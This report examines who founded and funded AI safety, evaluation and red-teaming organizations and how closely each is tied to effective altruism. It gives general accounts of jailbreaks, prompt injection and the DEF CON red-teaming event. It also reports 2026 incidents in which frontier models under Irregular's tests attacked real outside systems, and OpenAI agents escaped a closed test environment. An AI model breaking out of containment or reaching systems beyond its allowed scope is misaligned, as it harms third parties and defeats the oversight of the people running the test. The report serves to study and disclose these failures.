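Transluce's *Our Purpose* names two supporters, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, without giving amounts or dates. In 2023, before Transluce existed, Schmidt Sciences made Steinhardt a fellow for a project to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems, which is very close to Transluce's purpose. Halcyon, also a donor to AVERI, grew out of venture capital more than effective altruism.

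Transluce later set a one-year fundraising target of $11 million, including $2 million through Manifund. Manifund's page *Jacob Steinhardt* lists five donations totalling $40,250, or 2% of the $2 million. At the time, Transluce earned about 20% of its funding from customers and hoped to raise that share. Its customers include the European Union's AI Office, for which it works as a contractor.

Transluce seems to have closer ties to effective altruism than LawZero, even though its named supporters are from outside the movement. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* states that Steinhardt previously worked for Open Philanthropy, and Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* calls him a technical adviser to it. If he worked there for at least three months, that counts as earlier work in the movement. Transluce's founding letter also appeared on LessWrong. If Transluce's staff posted it, the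 organization meets the middle definition.

Open Philanthropy has also funded Steinhardt's university research. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years, mainly to pay students. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records $2,587,634 for computing in May 2025, seven months after Transluce opened. Both grants went to Berkeley, so they are not Transluce's first funding, but they show that Steinhardt, its chief executive, had a long relationship with the donor.

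LawZero and Transluce are also connected to each other, so they are not independent examples of how an outsider starts a safety organization. Bengio advises Transluce, and LawZero lists Steinhardt on its website. Open Philanthropy once gave Mila $50,000 for a workshop Steinhardt led on human-level AI.

### Humane Intelligence and AI Now

Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded Humane Intelligence in 2022, had a background in studying how technology affects people. She has a doctorate in political science and led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture before running Twitter's machine learning ethics team.

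Humane Intelligence is best known for helping to organize a public test of language models at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. More than 2,000 people took part. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make models from eight companies produce output they shouldn't, such as false information, prejudiced statements or a hidden credit card number. Participants did not know which company had made the model they were testing.

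The method was the same red-teaming that evaluation organizations use, but the testers were members of the public and most of the harms were ordinary ones. A later exercise with Singapore's government looked for cultural and linguistic bias with testers from nine Asian countries. It is unclear who first funded the organization, how much they gave, and how much of the early work depended on sponsors of particular events. The organization has no known founding tie to effective altruism, but without the first year's accounts, it is unknown whether its first funding had one.

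The AI Now Institute is older than most of the eight core organizations. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017. Crawford was a scholar of media and technology at Microsoft Research, and Whittaker led a research group at Google. The institute grew out of a symposium they had held with the Obama White House in 2016. It later left the university. Its current leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both previously advised the US Federal Trade Commission.

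AI Now studies surveillance, working conditions, the use of algorithms by public agencies and the concentration of power in a few companies. The MacArthur Foundation has supported it, but the source and size of its first grant are unclear. Both founders worked at large technology companies when they started AI Now, but they became prominent critics of the industry. One of them, Whittaker, helped organize a walkout by Google employees in 2018.

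### MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests that compare how fast different machines train and run AI models. Engineers and academics from organizations including Google, Baidu, Harvard and Stanford started MLPerf in 2018 and set up MLCommons as a nonprofit in 2020. Member companies pay dues and lend staff, so the nonprofit did not need a founding grant from a philanthropist.

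MLCommons formed a working group on AI safety in 2023 and released AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. The test sends a model about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. Other AI models classify each answer as safe or unsafe. MLCommons then compares the share of unsafe answers with that of reference models and gives a grade from "poor" to "excellent". It keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

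MLCommons has the least connection to effective altruism of the five but is also the least independent of the AI industry. Companies whose models it grades help fund it and write its tests. Its benchmark mainly measures whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, and was not designed to show whether an AI agent would deceive its developers or escape their control. Percy Liang, who helped lead the safety working group, was also Steinhardt's doctoral supervisor and now advises Transluce.

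In Asia, MLCommons works with the AI Verify Foundation, which a Singapore government agency set up in 2023 with companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The foundation develops open-source tools for testing AI systems. None of the eight core organizations was founded by a government and companies together, and a search limited to founders with philanthropic grants would miss the foundation.

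### Donors outside the movement

Schmidt Sciences appears most often among the alternative donors. It gave to LawZero and Transluce, and it has a programme on the science of trustworthy AI. But it also supports METR and FAR.AI, often alongside Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An organization with a Schmidt Sciences grant therefore has another source of money, but it may still have ties to effective altruism.

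Governments have started similar partnerships. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025 with over £15 million. The programme has since grown to £27 million and made its first 60 awards. UK AISI lists Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Halcyon Futures among the partners. A single grant may combine money from a government, a philanthropist and a frontier lab.

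In October 2025, Humanity AI, the largest coalition of older foundations, pledged $500 million over five years. Its ten members are MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, which lead it, the Ford, Mellon, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor, Lumina and Doris Duke foundations, and the Siegel Family Endowment. They chose five subjects: democracy, education, culture, work and the economy, and security. AI Now and Humane Intelligence already study much of this, and only security clearly leaves room for research on catastrophic risks.

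Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and training in 2025. Humanity AI began too late to be the first funder of any of the five organizations, so it could only affect the founding of groups that start in 2026 or later.

Some of its members already fund work on catastrophic risks. Packard supports METR, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for international dialogues between scientists on reducing the risks of AI. Packard filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under a programme on democracy, rights and governance, so this work may be becoming a regular part of its giving.

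In Europe, philanthropists have pooled smaller sums. European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund has granted €13.6 million since 2020, from 20 funders to public interest groups in 27 countries. That is about half of what LawZero had raised by the day it launched. The fund wants AI to serve "everyone, not just the powerful few", and it pays groups to influence policy and hold institutions to account.

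### Where AI safety ends

Whether outsiders founded many AI safety organizations depends largely on whether "AI safety" includes bias, labour and consumer harm. The five cases look quite different under the two boundaries:

| Organization | Founders' field | First money | Catastrophic risk in its work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LawZero | Machine learning | About $30 million from five named donors and possibly others | Central |
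| Transluce | Machine learning and cognitive science | Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures named; amounts unpublished | One subject among several |
| Humane Intelligence | Political science and technology ethics | Unclear | Minor |
| AI Now | Media and technology research | Unclear | Minor |
| MLCommons | Computer engineering | Company dues | One of 12 hazard categories |

If all five organizations count, three have no known tie to effective altruism. If only those with a substantial focus on catastrophic risk count, just LawZero and Transluce remain, and both had relationships with Open Philanthropy. The five were chosen for their differences, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage for the field, but they suggest why careful people could reach opposite answers depending on which organizations they count.

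The first argument for the narrower boundary is that the problems differ in kind. A company can find bias in a hiring program by comparing its decisions for different groups of applicants, but that comparison would not reveal a model that behaves well because it has detected a test. Safety and ethics researchers also seldom write papers together, as Roytburg and Miller found. Finally, a broad definition has no obvious limit. A trade union that bargains over scheduling software deals with harm from AI, but few people would call it an AI safety organization, and including every such group would do little to explain where Redwood or METR came from.

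However, "safety" has a much older meaning in engineering, where it covers any serious harm that a system may cause. An engineer's safety report on a car would include injuries even if they were not catastrophic. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, comes from that tradition. The methods also overlap, so it would be odd to count only work on catastrophic harm as safety research. Transluce has used automated testing both to find models that encourage self-harm and to get frontier models to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

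A definition of the field that requires a focus on catastrophic risk can also make the reasoning circular. Effective altruist donors did much to make that risk central to the field, so the definition will tend to select organizations they fund, and the finding that the movement founded most of the field would partly repeat the definition. However, LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, reached catastrophic risk through his own machine learning research and still raised much of his initial funding from the field's usual donors. Their prominence therefore reflects who was willing to fund such work as well as how people define it.

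Bengio rejects the choice between working on present harms and working on extinction risk. Obsolete, a publication about AI, describes ethics researchers who see talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, and people worried about extinction who pay those harms little attention. It presents Bengio as a counterexample to both because he spent years on AI ethics before he took up existential risk. LawZero's launch statement similarly lists algorithmic bias, misuse and loss of human control as dangers it wants to reduce. But its research programme is designed around loss of control, and how its staff spend their time is better evidence of where it belongs than a list of harms, which any organization can publish without working on them.

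Some organizations began with other issues and later took up catastrophic risk. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while she was at school, to oppose a California measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Four years later it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode's donors now include the Heising-Simons and Archewell foundations as well as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. It refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies but accepts donations from those companies' other employees. Someone classifying Encode by its present work would put it under catastrophic risk and might mistakenly attribute its founding to effective altruists or rationalists.

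## Venture-backed evaluation and red-teaming firms

Irregular, Gray Swan, Haize Labs and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are among the testers of AI models that are companies selling their work and raising venture capital. LawZero, by contrast, began with donations, and MLCommons with its members' dues.

### Why investors pay for red-teaming

Red-teamers try to find a system's faults before attackers do. A tester picks something the model should never do, such as reveal a customer's password, and tries different requests until the model does it. The developer can then use the successful attacks to retrain the model or build a filter that blocks similar requests. Two common attacks are the jailbreak, a request worded to make a model ignore its rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read.

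The same firm can sell both red-teaming and third-party assessment, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treats as distinct. Red-teaming probes particular safeguards in detail, while an assessment provides evidence about a broader claim, such as how much a model could help a hacker.

There are too few frontier labs to support a large industry, so investors are betting on the many other companies that want to use AI agents but worry about what the agents might do. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, which explains the venture firm's investment in Gray Swan, argues that businesses want agents but have no common method for testing one before giving it access to live data. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* adds that ordinary security filters look for inputs already known to be harmful, but an attacker can keep inventing new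 ones, and the attacker is increasingly another AI model that works faster than any human team. Wing concludes that only a model trained on a very large number of attacks can protect another model.

Labs are still valuable customers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* argues that working inside the labs lets Irregular see security problems early. All three investors were justifying deals they had just made, so their arguments are evidence of what they expect to sell, not of whether the products work.

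### Irregular

Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, founded Irregular in Israel in 2023, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. They first called it Pattern Labs. Irregular tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, from getting past antivirus software to running a whole operation on their own. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and governments.

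Irregular attracted little attention until 17 September 2025, when it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* also lists Swish Ventures, Wiz head Assaf Rappaport and Eon head Ofir Ehrlich as investors. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* gives a reported valuation of $450 million.

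Irregular's first funder is harder to identify. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, describes the $80 million as seed funding combined with a Series A, normally the next round, so the total doesn't show the size or date of the first investment. Irregular (2025) reports that the company already had annual revenue in the millions, so customers may have paid for some of its early work.

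### Gray Swan

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack before starting Gray Swan. Fredrikson is chief executive and Kolter is chief scientist. *Gray Swan AI*, a page in an online directory of AI tools, names Andy Zou as a third founder and dates the company to 2024. It also reports that Pillar VC led the seed round and that Gray Swan had raised about $5.5 million in total by then. The directory is a weak source and seems to have swapped the descriptions of Gray Swan's two main products.

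Gray Swan's Shade attacks a customer's AI system automatically, and its Cygnal makes the system follow the customer's rules while it runs, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Both products depend on Arena, a public competition in which more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier* (2026) reports that Arena has produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the models behind both products.

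Madrona and Wing led the $40 million Series A round that Gray Swan announced in 2026. The other investors were Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Hudson River Trading, Samsung Next and Magarac Venture Partners, which had invested before. Gray Swan claims more than 20 customers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Gray Swan Raises $40 Million Series A To Scale AI Security Platform*. The data company Snowflake builds Gray Swan's protections into its own AI products.

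Kolter also sits on the board of OpenAI, which works with Gray Swan. He can stay out of OpenAI's decisions about buying from Gray Swan, but if his firm found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the finding would still concern a company he helps govern.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, held an early stake in Gray Swan while the center's lobbying arm campaigned for SB 1047. Opponents of the California bill argued that he could profit from a law that made developers buy safety tests. In July 2024 he announced he was giving up his shares.

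### Haize Labs

Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded Haize Labs in New York. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* gives the year as 2023, but Simplify's *Haize Labs* reports that Tang, the chief executive, has dated its start to 2024. The venture firm General Catalyst led a $12.5 million seed round. Haize also went through AI Grant, a start-up programme that the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross created. Its early customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs.

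In September 2026, Haize's owners sold it to Beacon, a Toronto company that buys small software businesses and adds AI to them. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reports that Beacon plans to use Haize's testing and monitoring at 45 software companies. Nichols (2026), in *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability*, says the aim is to help Beacon's own businesses use AI they can trust.

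Haize had already begun building agents for businesses as well as testing them. The firm now belongs to a company with a direct interest in those agents passing. Investors can sell a testing company to the highest bidder, but a charity's directors cannot sell it for their own or its donors' profit.

### The AI Underwriting Company

AIUC sells insurance against the failures of AI agents, along with audits and certificates. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was the first person Anthropic hired to work on products and sales, and he sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety when AIUC launched in July 2025. Co-founder Brandon Wang had previously founded a consumer underwriting business. The third founder, Rajiv Dattani, worked with insurers as a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, then became METR's chief operating officer. AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches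 with $15M* and Insurance Journal (2025) both give this account of his career, which fits METR's tax filing.

Friedman's firm NFDG led the $15 million seed round, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The investment firms Emergence and Terrain also took part, as did Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and former security chiefs from Google Cloud and MongoDB.

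AIUC audits an AI company's agent before the company can get cover. The result affects the price and whether the company can get insured, as Reinsurance News explains, so a safer agent should cost less to insure. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* puts the maximum cover at $50 million.

AIUC's certificate resembles SOC 2, a standard report on a software company's security that business customers often ask to see. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) found that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate. It will be worth much more to them if their customers begin to demand it.

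### Ties to effective altruism

None of the investors named for these four firms is one of the effective altruist donors used to classify the other organizations. This is fairly good evidence that AIUC's first money did not come from those donors, because the investors in its seed round are known. The evidence is weaker for Irregular and Gray Swan, because it is unclear who made Irregular's first investment and the directory is the only source for who made Gray Swan's.

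AIUC's founders have the closest ties to AI safety nonprofits. If METR belonged on the list of effective altruist bodies, Dattani's job there would count as earlier work in the movement, and AIUC would meet the broad definition. METR's place on that list is debatable, however. Kvist's seat on the Center for AI Safety's board is weaker evidence, since it was not a job and the center's founder rejects the effective altruist label. AIUC came partly out of the AI safety field, but that alone does not mean it came out of effective altruism.

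Gray Swan's classification depends on whether Hendrycks counts as a founder. If he does, his Open Philanthropy fellowship is enough to meet the broad definition. If he was only an early shareholder, the fellowship doesn't count. Selling his shares later wouldn't change either result. Kolter and Fredrikson came to the subject through academic computer science.

Neither Irregular nor Haize Labs has an established tie to the movement, but without full records of their founders' earlier careers, the answer for both remains "unknown" rather than "no".

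### Paid testers and donor-funded evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. Even so, a firm has the same reason as Apollo not to offend a customer. There are so few frontier labs that losing one as a customer could cost a specialist tester a large share of its income.

How much this matters depends on what the customer wants from the test. A company that buys red-teaming for its own use wants the tester to find faults and has little reason to rehire a firm that misses them. The conflict is sharper when a lab plans to cite the results publicly as evidence that its model is safe. A tester could then please the lab without lying, perhaps by choosing an easier scenario or describing a weakness mildly.

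Insurance could correct some of this, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But Coverager reports that other insurers back AIUC's policies. If those insurers carry most of the losses, AIUC has less to lose from a lenient audit, though they might stop working with AIUC after too many claims.

A donor-funded evaluator can refuse the labs' money, as METR does, and can study questions that no customer would pay for. But donors who give because they fear a catastrophe may find alarming results more persuasive than reassuring ones, and an evaluator that repeatedly found little danger might struggle to raise money.

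Donor-funded evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts it has published require them to get its written approval before publishing research from their work. The contract terms and what assessors learn from unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for accuracy and confidentiality, and its examples of reports published after such a check come from METR, Irregular, and Apollo, which was still a nonprofit at the time. METR accepts free use of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI counts as a form of compensation.

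### Irregular and the 2026 incidents

In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered outside organizations' systems during tests that Irregular ran. The task was to break into a fictional company's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI told their models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Some models found real systems online and attacked them, often mistaking them for part of the exercise.

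Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, and Meta's model entered one outside service. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations. These figures can't be added together because models from several labs attacked the same website, whose name matched the fictional company's.

The July attack on Hugging Face was a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw to escape from a closed test environment. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, also links Irregular to that attack, but OpenAI's account contradicts this.

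#### Who found out and who told the public

Anthropic found its cases by searching 141,006 old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company told Irregular about the cases on 27 July and published its findings three days later. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI and Meta made their cases public in the first week of August.

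Google's cases became public only on 18 September, although Irregular had reported them to Google in late July. Google told the Guardian that it saw no need for an announcement because its model had done no damage, and that it had made sure the three companies knew. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told all four labs, but Anthropic says it told Irregular.

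#### Who took the blame

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Anthropic called the cause a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and conceded that both could have checked the connections and watched the tests more closely. It said it would make repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's account is more convincing than one that blames only the supplier, because Anthropic gave the models false information in its instructions and had the records in which it later found the attacks.

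Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the choice of the fictional company's name to "human oversight" and says the internet access was unintended. The firm typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. By its count, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the incidents hard to spot among the intended attacks. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers have it. It has disabled the faulty test, is adding more human review, and promises to publish guidance for other testers.

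Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three, only one of which involved the company name. Irregular's explanation therefore seems too narrow, even if unintended internet access was the cause in all three.

#### Whether payment was to blame

The incidents were containment failures, so they are poor evidence that paid testers hide bad results. Evaluators with other funding can make similar mistakes. When OpenAI disclosed the Irregular case, it also described an incident during tests by Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute. The institute's own monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, whereas Irregular's cases went unnoticed for weeks or months.

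Commercial pressure may have contributed. Labs want results quickly before a release, and a deadline of two or three days leaves little time to read long records. Irregular mentions the deadline but does not call it a cause. Four labs also relied on the same supplier, so the same weakness affected all of them at once.

The effect of the customer relationship is clearer in the disclosures. Irregular wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before publishing its account. Waiting let the labs finish their investigations, but it also let them decide when the public would learn of the incidents. Google would have stayed silent longer if journalists had not reported its cases. A donor-funded evaluator bound by a similar confidentiality agreement might also have had to wait.

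Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review of its incidents. METR would see all the transcripts and be able to test samples from the models. Unlike Irregular, METR would not be reporting on one of its own customers.

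## What share came from each network, and whether later changes altered it

In their first year of work, at least six of the eight core organizations had a tie to effective altruism or the rationalist community. Three certainly meet the middle definition, which requires a tie through a founder's earlier work or an incubator, plus one other tie of any kind. None can be shown to meet the narrow definition. The true counts may be higher because many answers are missing from public records.

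### The core eight

The table covers each organization's first year under any host, which is 2018 for GovAI and 2022 for METR. For Redwood, it uses 2021, when Redwood's alignment research began.

| Organization | Self-description | Earlier work | First money | Incubator or sponsor | Board and family | Announcement | Definitions certainly met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | None |
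| Redwood | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Middle, broad |
| ARC | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| METR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Yes | Broad |
| CAIS | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown | Middle, broad |
| Epoch AI | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Broad |
| FAR.AI | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Middle, broad |
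| Apollo | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Broad |

The confirmed counts are 0 of 8 under the narrow definition, 3 of 8 (38%) under the middle one and 6 of 8 (75%) under the broad one. If every unknown answer turned out to be "yes", all three counts would be 8 of 8.

The narrow definition doesn't give a useful estimate here because no founder is known to have claimed either label. Hendrycks rejects effective altruism, but the views of his co-founder Zhang are unknown, so their organization can't be counted as a "no".

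ARC's row looks odd given that Karnofsky was on its board by 2022, but its first-year directors and donors are unknown. ARC probably meets the broad definition. A single source, such as a copy of Christiano's launch announcement on LessWrong, would settle it.

It is uncertain which network GovAI came from, partly because Dafoe was not its only founder. GovAI's *Team* credits Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, with helping to co-found and lead GovAI, but does not describe her career before GovAI.

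Apollo comes close to meeting the middle definition. Hobbhahn belonged to Epoch while it was legally part of Rethink Priorities, so he may have been employed by a listed organization, but no published record shows his contract.

FAR.AI is marked "yes" for first money because Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave it about $4.2 million in its first year. Other donors probably didn't give more than that, since the group still had only 12 full-time staff at the end of 2023.

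#### Universities and AI companies

Some organizations belong to more than one of the four networks, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Universities rank first if founders are counted only by where they had worked or studied just before founding the organization. At least four of the eight organizations (GovAI, CAIS, Epoch and FAR.AI) had a founder who came from a university post or had just finished a doctorate. Three (ARC, METR and FAR.AI) had a founder who had worked at a frontier lab. Two (CAIS and FAR.AI) had a founder whom Open Philanthropy had supported, and one (Redwood) had a founder from MIRI.

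More of the eight organizations therefore had founders from universities than from effective altruism. Effective altruism leads only when money, sponsors and forums are also counted.

### How the count depends on the rules

Some coding decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. The next table shows the certain count after reversing each one separately. The narrow count is 0/8 in every case.

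| Change | Middle | Broad | Organizations that move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3/8 | 6/8 | None |
| Fiscal sponsorship counts as incubation | 5/8 | 6/8 | Epoch and Apollo enter the middle |
| First money doesn't count | 1/8 | 6/8 | CAIS and FAR.AI leave the middle |
| Forum posts don't count | 3/8 | 5/8 | METR leaves the broad |
| Redwood dates from 2019 | 2/8 | 6/8 | Redwood leaves the middle |
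| GovAI dates from 2021 | 3/8 | 7/8 | GovAI enters the broad |
| University centres count as listed bodies | 3/8 to 5/8 | 7/8 | GovAI enters the broad; GovAI and Epoch may enter the middle |

The broad count is fairly stable, between 5/8 and 7/8. The middle count ranges from 1/8 to 5/8 depending on the counting rule, so anyone who quotes it should also state the rule.

Leaving out first funding lowers the middle count the most. CAIS and FAR.AI each have a confirmed tie through a founder's earlier work, but their only other confirmed tie is to donors that almost everyone in the field approached. Someone who thinks a grant is weak evidence of an organization's origins can be sure only of Redwood, which also has confirmed ties through its board and job advertisements.

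GovAI's classification depends mostly on which date is used. In 2018, it was a university programme with no known tie to a listed body. By the time it left Oxford in 2021, it had a sponsor, donors and an adviser from within the movement.

If Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute counted as a listed body, GovAI would also qualify as incubated. GovAI would need another tie to meet the middle definition. The obvious candidate is Dafoe's job at the institute, but including it would come close to counting the same tie twice. Epoch would qualify if Besiroglu had spent at least three months there.

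### Adding 13 other organizations

Four other organizations had founders from AI companies (AI Futures Project, Palisade, AVERI and Sampura), five are commonly considered outside the movement (LawZero, Transluce, Humane Intelligence, AI Now and MLCommons), and four raised venture capital (Irregular, Gray Swan, Haize Labs and AIUC). These 13 bring the total to 21.

Only one of the 13, the AI Futures Project, certainly meets the broad definition. Adding the 13 to the core eight makes the certain count 7/21 (33%), less than half the share among the core eight alone. The middle count falls from 3/8 to 3/21 (14%).

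Part of this fall is due to missing information. Start-ups rarely publish their first investor's name or their founders' full careers, and an unknown answer lowers the certain count just as a "no" does. The upper figures are no more helpful. They are 21/21 for the broad definition, which would include even MLCommons, an industry consortium, and 20/21 for the other two, because the evidence is firm enough to rule out only LawZero.

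Counting probable ties gives a better guide, though it requires judgement. Palisade, LawZero and Transluce probably meet the broad definition, but a detail is missing in each case, such as the size of a grant or the length of a job. If ARC and GovAI also count, the total is 12 of 21 organizations (57%), including all eight core organizations but only 4 of the other 13.

Each of the 13 was included to illustrate a type of origin, so 57% is not an estimate for the field. Adding ten more insurance start-ups would lower the share even if the field stayed the same.

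### Who makes the lists

The core eight were chosen because they are well known, which probably biases the count in the other direction. An AI safety organization becomes well known partly because large donors support it, people discuss it on the forums and 80,000 Hours advertises its jobs. An equally good group without those advantages is less likely to appear on a list of eight. The result for the core eight therefore describes famous organizations rather than the whole field, which now has more than a hundred organizations.

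Directories cover more organizations, but each has its own criteria for inclusion. *AI Safety World*, an online map of the field, includes only entries that aim to reduce existential risk from AI, have produced at least one output towards that goal, and are still active and expected to produce more. It may make exceptions for new projects whose founders have a good record.

This rule would probably exclude AI Now, Humane Intelligence and MLCommons, which would raise the probable share from 12/21 to 12/18 (67%). A strict reader might also exclude Epoch, which takes no position on whether faster AI progress is good. The rule also removes organizations that have closed, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, so a count based on the map would cover only surviving organizations. The exception for founders with a good record favours people the map's editors already know.

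The research training programme MATS commissioned a broader census in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who did the work, describes an attempt to find every organization working on AI safety, whether through research, policy, training or another method, and to estimate each one's staff and spending. The contractor relied almost entirely on public information. MATS planned to publish the results later that year.

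The contractor, who claims to be at most on the edge of the field, gives good examples of what insiders overlook. One is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group founded by a former congressman. It has 34 employees and probably spends more than $20 million a year, yet the contractor had never heard of it. The contractor was also surprised to find the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of "AI psychosis", because they thought of "AI safety" primarily as preventing human extinction or disempowerment. Someone who started from harm to chatbot users would have made a different list.

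Counting is difficult even with a good list. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles research expenses for 26 groups and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, but much of that work is not about AI. Because China's AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions, it has no staff and almost no budget, and it is unclear whose previous jobs or first grant a coder should look up.

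Academic samples have a similar bias. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) took a list of 35 labs, along with individual researchers, from references in earlier work, then added organizations including the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and GovAI. This is a sensible way to collect papers, but it favours groups that researchers already cite, so it could easily miss a company that sells tests or a charity that mostly lobbies.

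A better estimate would need a random sample from a broad census, coded with the same six criteria. Even a sample of 40 organizations would represent the field better than the 21 here, provided someone could fill in enough of the unknowns.

### What has changed since the organizations began

Later changes can't alter who founded or first funded an organization, but they may make its origin less relevant today. The table separates four kinds of change that are easy to confuse.

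| Organization | Leadership | Board | Main funder | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI | Dafoe to Garfinkel | Two of five advisers from 2021 remain | Probably unchanged | University programme to sponsored project to charity |
| Redwood | Thomas to Shlegeris | Shlegeris joined; some departures unclear | Now unknown | Unchanged |
| ARC | Christiano still leads | Unknown since 2022 | Unknown | Unchanged |
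| METR | Barnes to Abele and back | Christiano left; full list unknown | From ARC's donors to a much wider group | Team inside ARC to charity |
| CAIS | Unchanged | Unknown | Open Philanthropy left; no single successor | Unchanged, but added a lobbying arm |
| Epoch AI | Sevilla stayed; Besiroglu left | Cotra joined; Besiroglu left | Unchanged | Sponsored project to charity |
| FAR.AI | Unchanged | Unknown | Tallinn at first; now probably Coefficient Giving | Unchanged |
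| Apollo | Hobbhahn stayed; research head changed | New company board | Donors at first; now investors too | Sponsored project to public benefit corporation |

Three of the eight organizations have changed their top leader, and four have changed their legal form. At least five have had changes on their boards or gained a new board. Only METR and CAIS have clearly lost or replaced their original main funder, though it is unknown whether several others have.

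#### Whether they have outgrown their origins

METR is the best evidence that an organization can move beyond its first donors, because its group of donors is now much wider. Apollo has also done so somewhat by taking investors, but CAIS's largest known replacement for its main donor is Tallinn, another early funder of the field.

GovAI has grown without becoming independent of its early donors. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and had 40 full-time staff by the end of the year. The institutional funders it names for 2025 are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, all close to effective altruism. Coefficient's 2025 grants of known size to GovAI total about $6.2 million, or 52% of GovAI's spending that year, though some of the money may be for later years.

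Changes of legal form are an even weaker guide to funding. Epoch is now an independent charity but still depends mainly on its first donor. Ought, an older alignment nonprofit, turned its research assistant Elicit into a public benefit corporation in 2023. In a comment on *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, Austin Chen of Manifund estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime and recovered about $8 million by selling its shares in Elicit. He added that Ought had recently given perhaps $1 million to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. If so, the spin-out made Ought a new donor to the rationalist community's central institution.

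The new leaders at GovAI, Redwood and METR also came from within. None of the eight is known to have hired a chief executive from outside the field.

#### Whether people and money still circulate

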